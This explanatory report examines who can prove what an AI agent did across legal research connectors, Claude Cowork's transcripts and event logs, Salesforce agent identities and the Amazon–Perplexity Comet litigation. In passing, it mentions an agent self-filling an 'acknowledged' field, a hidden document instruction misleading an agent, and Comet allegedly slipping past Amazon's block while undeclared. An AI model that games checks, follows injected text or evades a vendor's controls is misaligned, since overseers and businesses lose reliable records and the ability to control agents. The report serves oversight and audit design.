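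LexisNexis also has a commercial interest in the outcome, because Protégé competes with Claude as the place where lawyers do their work. Dickason denies that the policy is a competitive posture. Two weeks earlier, his company had announced that it was integrating Anthropic's legal plugins into Protégé. LexisNexis accepts Anthropic's software in an interface it controls, but sets strict conditions for sending its own material to interfaces that others control. Either concern about attribution or a wish to protect its market could explain this, and the post contains no data to show which explanation is right.

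### Who can test the answer the lawyer reads

Thomson Reuters can test CoCounsel's reports thoroughly. Its chief technology officer, Joel Hron, says in Computer Weekly's *Agentic workflows* that experts spent hundreds of thousands of hours on CoCounsel Bench, an internal evaluation framework. Under Thomson Reuters' *Product Specific Terms for Legal Products and Services with AI Functionality* (2026), the company may also evaluate customers' prompts and the resulting outputs, with automated safeguards to exclude sensitive ones. According to Thomson Reuters' August announcement (2026), the Deep Research Verify feature checks whether the cited authority supports specific assertions.

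All of this tests CoCounsel's output, but the lawyer relies on the answer Claude writes from it. MCP by default leaves the conversation with the host, so evaluating the final answer falls to the orchestrator and the customer. Suppose 95 of 100 reports are correct and Claude's rewriting keeps 95 percent of those correct. About 90 of the final memos would be correct, but the vendor's own score would still be 95. Claude might also catch a mistake in a report, which the vendor's score would not show either.

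A vendor can learn something about how its connector performs by acting as its own customer, as LexisNexis did when it tested models with its connector. But it has to guess what real lawyers attach, which other connectors they use and how they ask for changes. Hron expects Claude mostly to decide for itself when and how often to call CoCounsel, and says the company has "wide error bars" in its expectations. A test run in May also might not reveal much about answers in November if the model behind the assistant has changed.

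The customer is better placed. Dingman keeps a small set of test questions and reruns them whenever models or products change. A law firm that did this with questions it had already answered by hand would test the whole chain, including the instructions its lawyers normally give. It could also upload Claude's memo to CoCounsel for review, giving the vendor a chance to find what Claude had added or left out. This fits Hron's view, reported by LawNext at the launch, that work may begin in a general assistant but should finish in a professional system. As LawNext points out, that view suits Thomson Reuters because it makes the company's products indispensable.

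Outside tests of legal connectors from 2026 are scarce, and most of the available tests come from makers and individual users. DingDuff's founders gave one research assignment to Claude and ChatGPT, both using DingDuff's connector, and to CoCounsel and Protégé, then graded the memos themselves. Claude with DingDuff scored 11 out of 11 for legal accuracy, and all its citations were correct. *Claude Legal Is Here, and It’s Worth a Closer Look* (LLRX, 2026) describes a practitioner's test of Claude with another research service, Midpage, on a question about a road sign that injured a motorist. The practitioner found the analysis and citations accurate. Both tests are too small to estimate how often such answers are wrong.

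The best-known independent comparison is older and did not test connectors. In October 2025 the evaluation company Vals AI tested ChatGPT and three legal products on 200 US research questions, but Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that all the market leaders were missing. At least one major vendor took part but then did not want its results published, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). The latest independent figures on both publishers are in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), which found that Lexis+ AI answered 65 percent of queries accurately and Westlaw's AI research tool 42 percent. Both companies have since launched new products.

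### A correct report and a wrong memo

Suppose a buyer sues the garden-pump company over a faulty pump, fourteen months after delivery. The sales contract sets a one-year deadline for claims. The company's lawyer uses Claude's paperclip button to attach the service records, which show that the company spent three of those months trying to repair the pump. The lawyer asks Claude whether the claim is too late.

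Claude asks CoCounsel a general question about one-year deadlines without mentioning the repairs. CoCounsel correctly reports that courts in the state enforce such deadlines, citing page 412 of *Harlow v. Dean* (a case invented for this example). It also correctly reports that time the seller spends attempting repairs doesn't count toward the deadline, citing page 415. Under that rule, only eleven months count, so the buyer sued in time.

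The lawyer then asks for half a page. Claude writes that courts enforce one-year deadlines, links to *Harlow* and concludes that a claim after fourteen months is too late. The case exists, the link works, and page 412 supports the sentence beside the link. The lawyer asks the court to dismiss the claim, and the buyer's lawyer opposes the request by quoting page 415 of the same case.

An investigator who starts from the failed motion would have to consider five places where the error could have entered.

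| Possible error | Record that would show it | Who holds the record |
|---|---|---|
| The lawyer never mentioned the repairs | The request and the attached files | The orchestrator; the firm has its own copy of the files |
| Claude asked CoCounsel the wrong question | The tool call | The orchestrator and Thomson Reuters |
| CoCounsel missed the exception | The report, and the research steps behind it | Thomson Reuters; the orchestrator has only the report |
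| Claude dropped the exception | The report beside Claude's draft | The orchestrator; the firm if it saved both |
| The lawyer cut the exception while editing | Claude's draft beside the filed version | The firm if it saved the draft; otherwise it needs the orchestrator's copy |

Thomson Reuters can prove that CoCounsel's report cited page 415, which clears CoCounsel of the omission, but it can't tell who left the page out. The firm can discover the omission by comparing the report with its own filing. To find out whether Claude or a lawyer was responsible, it also needs Claude's draft. If nobody saved the draft, the firm depends on what Claude's session records contain. A vendor's records can also disappear quickly. DingDuff's privacy policy limits the storage of tool-call details to seven days, which protects clients' confidences, but most lawsuits last far longer.

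An added sentence is harder to trace than a missing one. Suppose Claude had also written, from its training, that the state's commercial code sets the same deadline, but the legislature had since amended the code. Comparing Claude's answer with the report would show that the sentence was added, but not where it came from, because an ordinary log records the model's inputs and outputs but not which input produced which sentence. A link at the end of the paragraph would make the problem worse by suggesting that *Harlow* supported all of it.

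One remedy is to display the vendor's report unaltered beside Claude's version. The connector can already put a CoCounsel panel into the conversation, according to the later edition of Thomson Reuters' *CoCounsel Legal MCP Connector*, but the guide does not specify what the panel shows. If it showed the full report, the lawyer could have seen page 415 without leaving Claude.

### What the lawyer has to verify

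Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, says the lawyer's duty to check citations comes from the American Bar Association's Model Rules 1.1 (competence) and 3.3 (candour toward the court), on which most US states base their own rules. Before filing, the lawyer has to check that each cited case exists, that any quotation is exact, that the cited page supports the claim beside it and that the law is still in force.

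Rule 3.3 also requires lawyers to disclose directly contrary authority from the controlling jurisdiction if their opponent has not. Page 415 of *Harlow* could well qualify. Claude's memo did not cite that page, so a lawyer who followed every link but read only the cited pages would miss it.

Courts have become less patient with failures to check citations. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) identifies more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations and describes judges turning to heavier sanctions because lighter ones had not worked. Thomson Reuters' usage policy adds a contractual duty to have a qualified professional review an output before anyone uses it to give legal advice.

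### Why citation links are not enough

A working link shows that a source exists and saves the lawyer from having to find it. It doesn't show that the source supports the claim, which AI checkers are much worse at judging. Verma took real citations from court opinions and legal briefs and changed some of them. He then gave fourteen model configurations each passage with the cited text, so they did not have to search. The models caught 93 to 100 percent of the errors when he substituted an unrelated case. When he changed only the page, they caught 37 to 61 percent in court opinions and 52 to 83 percent in briefs. They tended to accept a page because it dealt with the right topic.

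When given a stricter instruction to check the cited page, the models caught more errors but also raised more false alarms. Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly flagged only 4 percent of valid citations in court opinions, the lowest share of any model tested, but it also caught the fewest wrong pages. Verma introduced the errors artificially and did not test newer models such as Claude Fable, so today's rates may be better. But he studied citations to real cases on the right subject that do not support the claim, and a working link makes such citations look sound.

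Giving the checker search tools only partly helps. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and let GPT-5 look up the sources. It found 84 percent of the errors overall but only 53 percent of the wrong page references. Its combined accuracy score implies that roughly six in ten of its warnings were false alarms, each of which takes a lawyer time to check.

DingDuff's citation checker leaves the lawyer to judge whether a passage supports a claim and whether the case is still good law. Ordinary code, not a model, compares each quotation with the downloaded source, and the lawyer sees the claim and the passage side by side. If the checker can't retrieve a source, it flags the citation in red. Stephanie Duff-O'Bryan, the other founder, still reads the cases herself before filing and runs a separate check on whether later decisions have affected them.

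Links also help only people who can open them, and CoCounsel's links lead to Westlaw, which requires a subscription. Liu and colleagues found that restricted access to legal databases hampered both AI checkers and people without a lawyer. If the buyer in the pump case had had no lawyer and no subscription, perhaps nobody would have quoted page 415 to the judge.

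## The orchestrator's own log in Claude Cowork

To learn whether Claude or the lawyer dropped page 415, the law firm needs Claude's draft. Whether the firm can get it depends on the product the lawyer used, the plan the firm pays for and several settings that someone has to choose in advance. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, is a useful case because the record it keeps changed so much in one year. It reads and edits files in folders the user connects, calls outside services through MCP connectors and carries out multi-step tasks. Anthropic is both the model provider and the orchestrator.

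### No audit record at launch

Cowork's first research preview appeared on 12 January 2026, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*. In late March, Anthropic's *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* still stated that Cowork activity did not appear in audit logs (lists of logins and other actions, without any conversation), data exports or the Compliance API, the interface a customer's reviewers and their software use to fetch records. Anthropic told organisations that needed audit trails, "do not enable Cowork for regulated workloads." The conversation history stayed on each user's computer, where administrators could not manage or export it.

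Some customers took the warning seriously, including Syracuse University, which has an Enterprise plan and kept Cowork switched off for everyone. In February, the university's *Claude Cowork* called the missing audit record the most critical concern. The university also pointed out that the history might stay on a laptop indefinitely or disappear when someone reimaged the machine. An investigator would face a further problem because the person whose request might be in question held the only copy.

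Anthropic moved Cowork to general release on 9 April, before it had closed this gap. Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise* announced a more detailed stream of events for administrators, including tool calls and whether a person or a setting had approved each action. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, transcripts became available in beta to Enterprise customers on 3 August for web and mobile sessions and on 11 August for desktop sessions, and both left beta on 26 August. A company that had used Cowork on its desktops since January therefore had no transcripts it could retrieve for seven months.

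One of the three original gaps is still open. According to Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork*, the audit log export contains no Cowork events, so an administrator who checks only the export could conclude that nobody used Cowork.

### Transcripts and events

The transcript and the event stream are separate records of the same work. Anthropic stores the transcripts, and the customer downloads them. Cowork sends the events in OpenTelemetry format to the customer's own log system while the agent is working.

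Anthropic assembles the transcript of a desktop session from the requests that reach its servers, so the customer doesn't have to install anything. According to Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts*, a transcript contains the user's messages, Claude's replies, and the tool calls with their arguments and the text of their results. Each session also has a user identifier, an organisation, a product name and timestamps. The default download cuts each argument or result at 10,000 bytes, but the customer can request a limit of about a megabyte.

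The transcript always leaves out the model's reasoning, the list of tools available to it and the system prompt, which is the standing text the application gives the model before the user types anything. It also replaces images and PDFs with placeholders. When Claude answers from a web search, the transcript keeps the text of the answer but drops the citations. Without the reasoning, an auditor could not see a plan to refund 480 euros that Claude abandoned before making any call.

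The transcript also omits anything on the user's computer that never reached Anthropic. Suppose Claude writes a program to tidy a folder, and the program deletes a contract by mistake. The transcript includes the program, but it records the deletion only if the program reported it back to Claude. Companies can fill part of this gap by running their own security software inside Cowork's virtual machine. This option is in beta and covers only sessions on the user's computer.

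An application normally sends the earlier conversation back to the model with each new request, and it could have altered that history. Helpfully, the transcript labels the authorship of an earlier reply as unverified if the reply is attributed to Claude but does not match one that Anthropic captured.

The event stream contains shorter entries, which Cowork sends when the user submits a message, the model replies, a person or the software decides whether to allow a tool call, the call finishes, or a request to the model is made or fails. Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* explains that all the events set off by one message share a `prompt.id`, so an administrator can collect everything Claude did in response. Anthropic still says, as it did in March, that the stream "doesn't replace audit logging for compliance purposes". Its advantages over the transcript are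 that it records approvals and that the customer keeps the only authoritative copy.

The second advantage matters because the orchestrator can change what old entries show. On 24 September Anthropic stopped returning file names and document titles in its activity feed, a list of account events in the Compliance API, even for entries from before that date. The purpose was probably privacy, since some keys give access to the feed but not to conversations, and a customer whose key has broader access can still look up the names. But only customers who had already copied the old entries kept the originals.

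### One approved refund in both records

Suppose the garden-pump company uses Cowork on an Enterprise plan, and its employee makes the same request on a desktop computer. Claude proposes a refund of 960 euros, Cowork asks for permission, the employee agrees, and the payment service returns "Refund completed".

The transcript contains the employee's sentence, the tool call, the payment service's reply and Claude's closing message, in that order. The tool call block has a name such as `mcp__payments__create_refund` and arguments that include the 960 euros. An auditor can see that the employee mentioned one broken pump and that Claude refunded two. The documented fields don't include one for approval, so the auditor can't see whether anyone agreed to the call.

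The event stream records the approval in a decision event, which contains the word `accept` and a source. The June edition of Anthropic's *Monitoring* lists six possible sources, including `config` for a setting and `user_temporary`, which, judging by its name, is a person's temporary approval. By default, the stream omits the employee's words, Claude's words, the arguments of the call and even the name of the payment service. The customer has to switch these details on.

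The table uses the five facts from the first section. "Default" means the company has connected a log system but has not turned on content capture.

| Fact | Event stream, default | Event stream, content on | Transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | When the employee wrote, and how long the message was | The message | The message |
| Authority | The employee's account and, in recent versions, the permission mode | The same | The employee's account |
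| Approval | Accept or reject, and the source of the decision | The same | Nothing |
| Call | A tool ran at a certain time | The refund tool, the payment number and 960 euros | The same, with room for much longer arguments |
| Effect | Success or failure, and the size of the reply | The same, plus the text of any error | The payment service's reply |

A default stream would show the auditor that someone approved something and that it worked. With both records at full settings, the auditor has the request, the decision, the call and the vendor's reply. Evidence of authority remains weak in every column, because neither record includes the access token or the 500-euro limit in force at the time.

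Even when the orchestrator's log records `accept`, it can't show whether the employee saw the refund amount. None of the fields in the June edition holds the wording of the permission request, and the additions Anthropic has described since then concern the permission mode, the automatic approver and a request number. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* also says that approval for connector tools that can change data is "per task" by default. If one approval lasts for the whole task, the employee may have agreed to a 40-euro refund at the start and never have seen the later one.

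In the mode that Cowork calls "Automatically approve", a classifier (a program that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable ones) can decide instead of a person. The event then lists its source as `config` and includes the classifier's verdict. An investigator therefore needs to read the source as well as the decision to tell whether an `accept` represents human consent.

The *Compliance API FAQ* names organisation and user identifiers as the keys the two records share, and the documented transcript fields don't include `prompt.id`. If an employee issued six refunds that afternoon, the auditor would find six calls and six decisions under the same account and would have to pair them by time. This is the same problem as with the two entries for 14:02, except that both records now belong to a single orchestrator.

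### Settings that decide whether a record exists

If the pump company keeps the default settings, it gets neither record of a desktop session. The computer sends out no events until an administrator enters the address of a log system, and Anthropic captures no transcript for the customer until someone turns on the Compliance API. The only history is on the employee's computer, as it was in January.

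The records a company can get depend first on the plan it pays for, and only then on its settings. The event stream requires a Team or Enterprise plan, and transcripts of Cowork sessions require Enterprise. A small pump company on a Team plan could get at most the records in the third column of the table, which would show what Claude asked the payment service to do but not the service's response.

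On an Enterprise plan, only the Primary Owner can turn on the Compliance API, according to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations*. Desktop capture starts then and does not include earlier activity. In its course for administrators, Anthropic advises companies to start recording before employees get access, because missing records cannot be recovered later. The course also allows a company to leave the API off if nobody there would review the records, provided that it writes down what would lead it to reconsider. Leaving it off is a poor choice for a company whose agents can move money, because a transcript can be valuable in a dispute even if nobody reviews transcripts daily.

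The third choice is whether to capture content in the event stream. A company turns this on with a policy on each employee's device. The default appears to have changed. Spencer Niemi, writing for the log-search company Elastic, described a Cowork export that included full details automatically. Current versions of the desktop application send only metadata unless the policy turns on content capture, while some older versions still send content. Two employees could therefore leave different records of the same request because one of them had postponed an update.

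The policy makes no difference to sessions that an employee starts on the web or a phone, or to scheduled tasks in the cloud. These produce only metadata, so the company depends on the transcript for the content. Cloud sessions also need a log system that Anthropic's servers can reach over the public internet. If its address doesn't meet the requirements, sessions on employees' computers can keep reporting while cloud sessions send nothing.

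Transcripts also exclude some sessions, mostly in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers. Anthropic's August announcement, *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*, excluded Claude Code on the web and sessions that run through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry. Those exclusions still apply, as does one for programmers who log in with a developer key. Coverage has since grown to include Claude's add-ins for Microsoft 365 and, in beta, its browser extension. Sessions under a zero-retention agreement never appear. An employee who does similar work in a different Claude product can therefore go unrecorded without intending to hide anything.

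OpenAI has made some of the same choices for Codex, its coding agent. *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability* (Vaughan, 2026) describes an event stream that records whether a user or a setting approved, denied or aborted a tool call. The stream hides the user's prompts by default. Codex also records the approval policy and sandbox mode at the start of each session, so an investigator can see part of what authorized later calls. Logs from OpenAI's separate compliance platform for enterprise customers can feed the same kinds of security software as Anthropic's logs.

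### How long the record lasts

Anthropic keeps desktop transcripts for six years by default. If a customer sets its own retention period, which must be at least 30 days, that period also applies to the transcripts. Anthropic keeps transcripts for at most 30 days for organisations that have enabled its settings for American health-privacy law.

The retention period runs separately for each request to the model, so a long session loses its beginning first. Suppose the pump company keeps transcripts for 30 days. The employee asks for the refund on 1 March, Claude waits for a form from the buyer, and the refund is paid on 20 March. On 5 April the transcript still shows the payment of 960 euros, but a placeholder has replaced the employee's instruction about one broken pump, which would have shown that the payment was wrong.

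Cloud sessions have no default limit, but they are easier to lose. If a user deletes one, nobody can recover its transcript through the Compliance API. An employee who realises that a refund has gone wrong could delete the company's best evidence, perhaps just to tidy up. The event stream would remain in the company's own system, but for a web session it would contain no content.

The transcript may also mark a missing message as `not_captured`. Anthropic uses that label when no content is available, including when it holds the content but withholds it under its data-handling policies. The customer can't tell whether Anthropic has the missing content. In a dispute with Anthropic over, say, whether Claude had misread an instruction, the customer would have to ask Anthropic what the gap meant.

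Copying the transcripts out of Claude early enough solves most of this. Anthropic's list of outside tools includes Global Relay, which archives Claude conversations for financial firms that must keep business records. Once the archive has collected a session, its copy survives a shortened retention period or a deletion in Claude.

### What the payment vendor can obtain

The payment vendor can't read any of these records. Only the customer's owners can create a key that reads transcripts, and the key works only for organisations they control. If the payment vendor had its own Enterprise plan and requested the pump company's session by its number, it would get "404 Not Found". Anthropic returns the same answer for a session that never existed, so the vendor couldn't tell from it whether the session exists.

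Anthropic's *Observability for developers building connectors* (2026) introduced a dashboard for connector developers in June, but Anthropic's *Managing your listing* mentions no session records in it. The dashboard also leaves out any time window with fewer than five calls and any Claude product with fewer than 50 calls in a week. These thresholds protect individual users, but a refund dispute usually concerns a single call.

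So the vendor has to ask the pump company, which may be the party making a claim against it. The pump company can download the session and pass on all of it, or only the part that helps its case. The documented format has no signature that would let the vendor check that the text is complete and unedited. A contract could require the customer to hand over the full session within a set time, which seems reasonable for a service that moves money. Without such a clause, the vendor has only its own log to use in a dispute with a customer who has read both sides of the exchange.

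### The objection to recording everything

Employees have good reason to dislike full capture. They type half-formed thoughts into an assistant and paste in passwords. Anthropic masks none of this in transcripts and tells customers to treat them as sensitive. Anthropic's *Who owns and manages the data of my team?* tells employees that the Primary Owner can request their data, but someone who deletes a conversation may still assume it is gone. In the Microsoft 365 add-ins, deletion affects only the employee's side, and the captured session stays until its retention period ends. Customers can't delete desktop transcripts early either. If they shorten the retention period, the Compliance API no longer shows the older transcripts, but Anthropic still stores each message for the period that applied when it captured the message.

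The scope of the record also keeps growing. Since 15 October, the API has returned, in beta, the standing instructions each employee has saved for Claude. An investigator could use them to explain Claude's actions, for example if an employee had saved "always refund the whole order". They may also include things an employee wrote about their health or working habits and never expected a reviewer to read.

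Metadata is a compromise that is enough for many purposes, such as counting tool calls, finding failures and checking how often employees let Claude proceed without asking. But it isn't anonymous, because it always includes the user's email address and the paths of connected folders, and a folder name can reveal a redundancy plan. A company also can't use it to find the error in the refund, because it contains neither the employee's words nor the amount.

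The pump company would do better to record content where the agent's actions can cost it a lot of money, and to restrict who may read that content. The event stream's policy is set per device, so the company could turn on content capture for the people who issue refunds and leave it off for everyone else. Transcripts are harder to limit this way, because the Compliance API covers the whole organisation and the group with the strictest need for deletion determines how long everyone's transcripts are kept. The company has to protect transcripts by controlling access to them. It can give the key to one reviewer, require a reason for each search and tell employees in advance what it keeps.

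Companies can also keep some material out of the record. With a feature called inference hooks, Anthropic sends each prompt to a server the customer chooses, which allows or refuses it before Claude answers. The server could block a prompt that contains a password, but it has to read every prompt to do so. If the company logs the prompts there, it creates another copy of the conversations it was trying to protect.

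## The vendor's own log when an agent acts for a customer

A vendor that can't read the orchestrator's transcript still has its own log. How much the vendor can prove from that log depends on how agents reach its service and whose name they use there. Salesforce, which sells software for managing sales and client records, invites outside agents and checks their credentials. Amazon used a technical block to try to keep Perplexity's undeclared shopping agent out of its store, and sued Perplexity when the block failed.

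### What Headless 360 opens

Headless 360 is Salesforce's 2026 programme for letting agents use its platform without its web pages. Salesforce announced that everything on the platform "is now an API, MCP tool, or CLI command". (An API lets one program call another, and a CLI command is an instruction typed into a terminal.) On its developers' blog, Salesforce (2026) counts more than 4,000 APIs, 220 commands, 60 MCP tools and 30 "coding skills". The APIs already existed, and Salesforce acknowledges on the blog that developers have worked this way before. But an agent can now combine these functions in ways that no developer wrote in advance.

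Suppose the garden-pump company keeps its client records in Salesforce. An agent has to authenticate, and the pump company's settings determine what it may read or change. Salesforce's servers apply those settings to each call, so the orchestrator can't skip them. Salesforce also keeps the record of any change, because the change happens in its database. Each client record shows which user last edited it and when. For fields the pump company chooses to track, Salesforce also stores the old and new values.

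### What goes with the screen

The pump company's employee, whom we can call Jana Weber, used to change a buyer's discount on a Salesforce page. The company had set up the page to show a yellow warning if the buyer had unpaid invoices, and an "Are you sure?" prompt before saving a discount above 10 percent. An agent that calls the database directly triggers neither the warning nor the prompt.

As with the 500-euro refund limit, a rule that exists only on the page doesn't stop an agent. Salesforce therefore tells developers on its blog to move such rules into validation rules, the sharing model and Apex. A validation rule is a formula that Salesforce checks when someone saves a record. It can, for example, reject a discount above 20 percent. The sharing model determines which users can see or edit which records. Apex, Salesforce's programming language, handles rules too complicated for a formula,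 such as comparing a discount with the profit on every open order.

This works well for prohibitions but badly for warnings, because a validation rule accepts or rejects a change, while a warning gives a person a fact and leaves the decision to them. The pump company could try to rebuild the warning by rejecting any large discount unless the call includes a field called "unpaid invoices acknowledged". But the agent could fill in "yes" itself, and the log would then contain an acknowledgement that no human gave. A false acknowledgement would be worse than a missing one, because an auditor might believe it.

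Salesforce also loses its indirect evidence of what Weber saw. When it served the page itself, it could reconstruct the warning from the page's design and the invoices open at the time. With Headless 360, a developer defines a function once and it can appear in Slack, ChatGPT, a phone app or a web page. Salesforce owns Slack, so it still controls that screen, but if Weber works in ChatGPT, only OpenAI knows what she saw.

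### Whose name goes in the log

At 10:14 one morning, the buyer's discount rises from 5 to 15 percent. Weber's manager asks who did it. The answer in the vendor's log depends on how the assistant signed in. These simplified entries, with invented values, record the same change under three arrangements:

```
Borrowed login
  10:14:07  user=jana.weber        agent=(none)
            record=8841  discount: 5% -> 15%

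Agent's own account
  10:14:07  user=office-assistant  agent=(none)
            record=8841  discount: 5% -> 15%

Token naming both
  10:14:07  user=jana.weber        agent=office-assistant
            record=8841  discount: 5% -> 15%
```

With a *borrowed login*, the assistant uses Weber's password or a browser where she is already signed in. It can do anything she can do, and the vendor's log records her name. If Weber tells her manager that she never touched the discount, the log can't show whether she is right. A token she grants through an OAuth login page is somewhat better because it normally identifies the application that requested it. But some services store the application's name only in a separate list of logins, so the client record itself still shows only Weber's name.

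With *its own account*, the assistant signs in as a user that an administrator created for it. The vendor can identify everything the agent did, limit its permissions and switch it off without locking out an employee. But as with older shared service accounts, Weber's name no longer appears in the vendor's log, and the manager needs the orchestrator's log to find out who made the request. The assistant's account must also be able to do whatever any of its users legitimately need, so an intern who may not change discounts can ask the assistant to change them. The vendor checks the assistant's rights and allows the change. Security engineers call a program that can be misused this way a "confused deputy".

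A *token naming both*, as used in "on-behalf-of" delegation, takes an extra step. Weber signs in, the assistant presents a credential of its own, and an identity service combines the two into a short-lived token. OAuth has had a format for this since 2020, in an extension called token exchange. The important part of the token is short:

```
{ "sub": "jana.weber",
  "act": { "sub": "office-assistant" } }
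```

The field `sub` identifies the person whose authority the agent is using, and `act` identifies the party acting. The vendor can require that both have permission, which would stop the intern. If the assistant hands the job to another agent, the new token can nest the assistant's name inside the new agent's, which preserves the chain of delegation for an investigator. The MCP maintainers' plans for agent identity are similar.

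The vendor still has to write both names into its log, and even then the entry can't show that Weber asked for 15 percent. She may have typed 10, or a hidden instruction in a document may have misled the agent. But the manager can use the entry to find the right person to ask and the right orchestrator to approach for a record of the conversation.

### Comet in the Amazon store

Perplexity has tried two of these arrangements on Amazon. Kaba (2025), a lawyer for Amazon, says in *Demand to Cease and Desist* that in 2024 a Perplexity feature called "Buy with Pro" placed shoppers' orders through a small number of Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. Amazon's records would have shown Perplexity's account as the buyer, and Kaba complains that shoppers could have trouble returning goods. This problem can arise when an agent uses its own account, because the store deals with the account holder.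 According to Kaba, Perplexity agreed to stop.

In 2025 Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional AI agent that acts in the shopper's own account. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Smith (2026) describes how it works. Comet runs on the shopper's computer. When the shopper asks for a product, the agent takes screenshots of the Amazon page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. Perplexity is the orchestrator, Amazon is the vendor, and the shopper is both user and customer. Unlike the pump company's suppliers, Amazon had no agreement with the orchestrator about the agent's access.

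Suppose a shopper asks Perplexity's Comet for the cheapest gardening gloves in size L, and the agent orders size M with paid express delivery. Amazon's log shows the shopper's account, the pages the browser requested and the order, as if the shopper had chosen the wrong size. Amazon can prove which page it served but has no way to tell whether a person or a program read it. Perplexity's servers received the screenshots and sent the instructions, so Perplexity could have kept evidence of what went wrong.

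Amazon's proposed remedy uses the *user-agent string*, a line of text that a browser sends with every request to identify itself. Amazon publishes "Agent Terms" as part of its Conditions of Use. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks such documents, reproduces a clause that requires every agent to add `Agent/` and its name to this string. The clause also bans concealment and requires agents to stay out if Amazon has asked them to. An agent that complied would leave a log entry with the shopper's account and the agent's name, much like the token naming both, but the name would be weaker evidence because it is unverified, like the application name in an MCP call.

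Perplexity's Comet browser did not identify its agent. Kaba says that Amazon spotted the agent in early August 2025, although Comet presented itself as Google's Chrome browser. Amazon asked Perplexity to declare the agent, Perplexity refused, and Amazon put up a technical block. Kaba alleges that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got around the block. The companies still dispute whether Perplexity knowingly altered Comet's user-agent string to do so.

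### What the two companies argued

Kaba's letter of 31 October 2025 gave Perplexity until 3 November to identify the agent. In November, Amazon sued in a federal court in California under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. Amazon argued that the store had to authorise the visit as well as the shopper, and that it had expressly refused. It also said that an undeclared agent prevented it from managing security risks and might choose a poor price or delivery method.

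Perplexity replied that the agent acts for the user. In a company post quoted by CX Dive, it accused Amazon of rejecting people's right "to have an assistant or an employee acting on your behalf". In its narrower legal argument, Perplexity maintained that only Comet's users, not the company itself, had accessed Amazon's servers (SiliconANGLE, 2026). It compared the agent to Apple's Safari browser filling in an address at checkout.

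Neither comparison is quite right. Safari fills in boxes on a page the shopper has chosen, while Comet's agent finds the page itself, following instructions from Perplexity's servers. An employee can act for an employer and still give a name when the shop asks for one. Perplexity argues well that a shopper may delegate an errand, but it doesn't explain why the shop shouldn't know.

### The rulings so far

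In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon's request for a *preliminary injunction*, a temporary order that applies until the court decides the whole case. She had indicated at the hearing that it was a close call. Courthouse News' *Amazon wins block against AI-powered shopping assistant* reported that she found Amazon would probably succeed under both laws. She held that Comet entered password-protected accounts with the shopper's permission but without Amazon's. She also found that Amazon's losses, including many hours of staff time spent detecting and blocking the agent, far exceeded the 5,000 dollars that the federal law requires.

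The order had little practical effect. Chesney delayed it for a week, and on 17 March the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused it for the length of the appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

On 4 August, three appeals judges cancelled the injunction. Smith wrote for the court that Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had "accessed" its computers, a term the Supreme Court reads as gaining entry. He relied on a technical description in a brief that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) filed jointly with Mozilla and others, which says that only the browser communicates with Amazon and Perplexity's servers never do so directly. The law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and Smith concluded that an AI agent is a tool and not a person. On the evidence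 so far, the user, rather than Perplexity, had gained entry with the agent's help.

Smith found that neither of two earlier cases matched. Facebook won against Power Ventures, a company that kept causing messages to appear on Facebook after a demand to stop, but the court simply assumed that the company had access. In a case about BrandTotal, a browser extension passively copied pages that Facebook sent to its users, and Comet does more. The uncertainty favoured Perplexity because courts read ambiguous criminal laws narrowly. Smith also worried that Amazon's interpretation could make shoppers accomplices to a federal crime.

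The evidence of harm did not persuade him either. He called the damage to the shopping experience abstract, and noted that shoppers had chosen to use the agent. Only one of the security risks in the Amazon expert's declaration involved a shopping website, and that site wasn't Amazon's.

The ruling happens to match Amazon's log, which names the shopper, but it settles only who "accessed" the store under two anti-hacking laws. Smith left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways for what its agent does, for example under tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence. The opinion does not decide who has to pay if the agent orders the wrong gloves. Smith also left open whether other facts might show that Perplexity controlled the agent closely enough to have entered Amazon's servers itself. Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026), lawyers who wrote about the decision for retailers,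 call it an "early and influential guidepost". That fairly describes how people will use it, though Smith expressly denied creating a new legal regime for agents.

Amazon then asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On 10 September the court rejected Amazon's latest request and left the August ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

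The dispute has since returned to the trial court. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law instead of hacking law. Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. Perplexity's server records could matter a lot, because the August ruling depended on what those servers did and didn't do. Kaba's letter had already told Perplexity to preserve all documents about Comet and Amazon. Amazon could not have seen the server records in its own log, but a lawsuit gives it a way to demand them. After the September filing, no court had yet decided whether Perplexity must identify its agent or whether Amazon's terms bind it.

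### What a vendor can still do

The August ruling does not require Amazon to serve an agent. On 20 September, Amazon began blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from Muse. People who sent Muse to shop there saw a popup that began, "Continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use". According to Constantin, Amazon objects that Muse does not identify itself and appears to capture customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse stores these details securely and can use them without seeing them.

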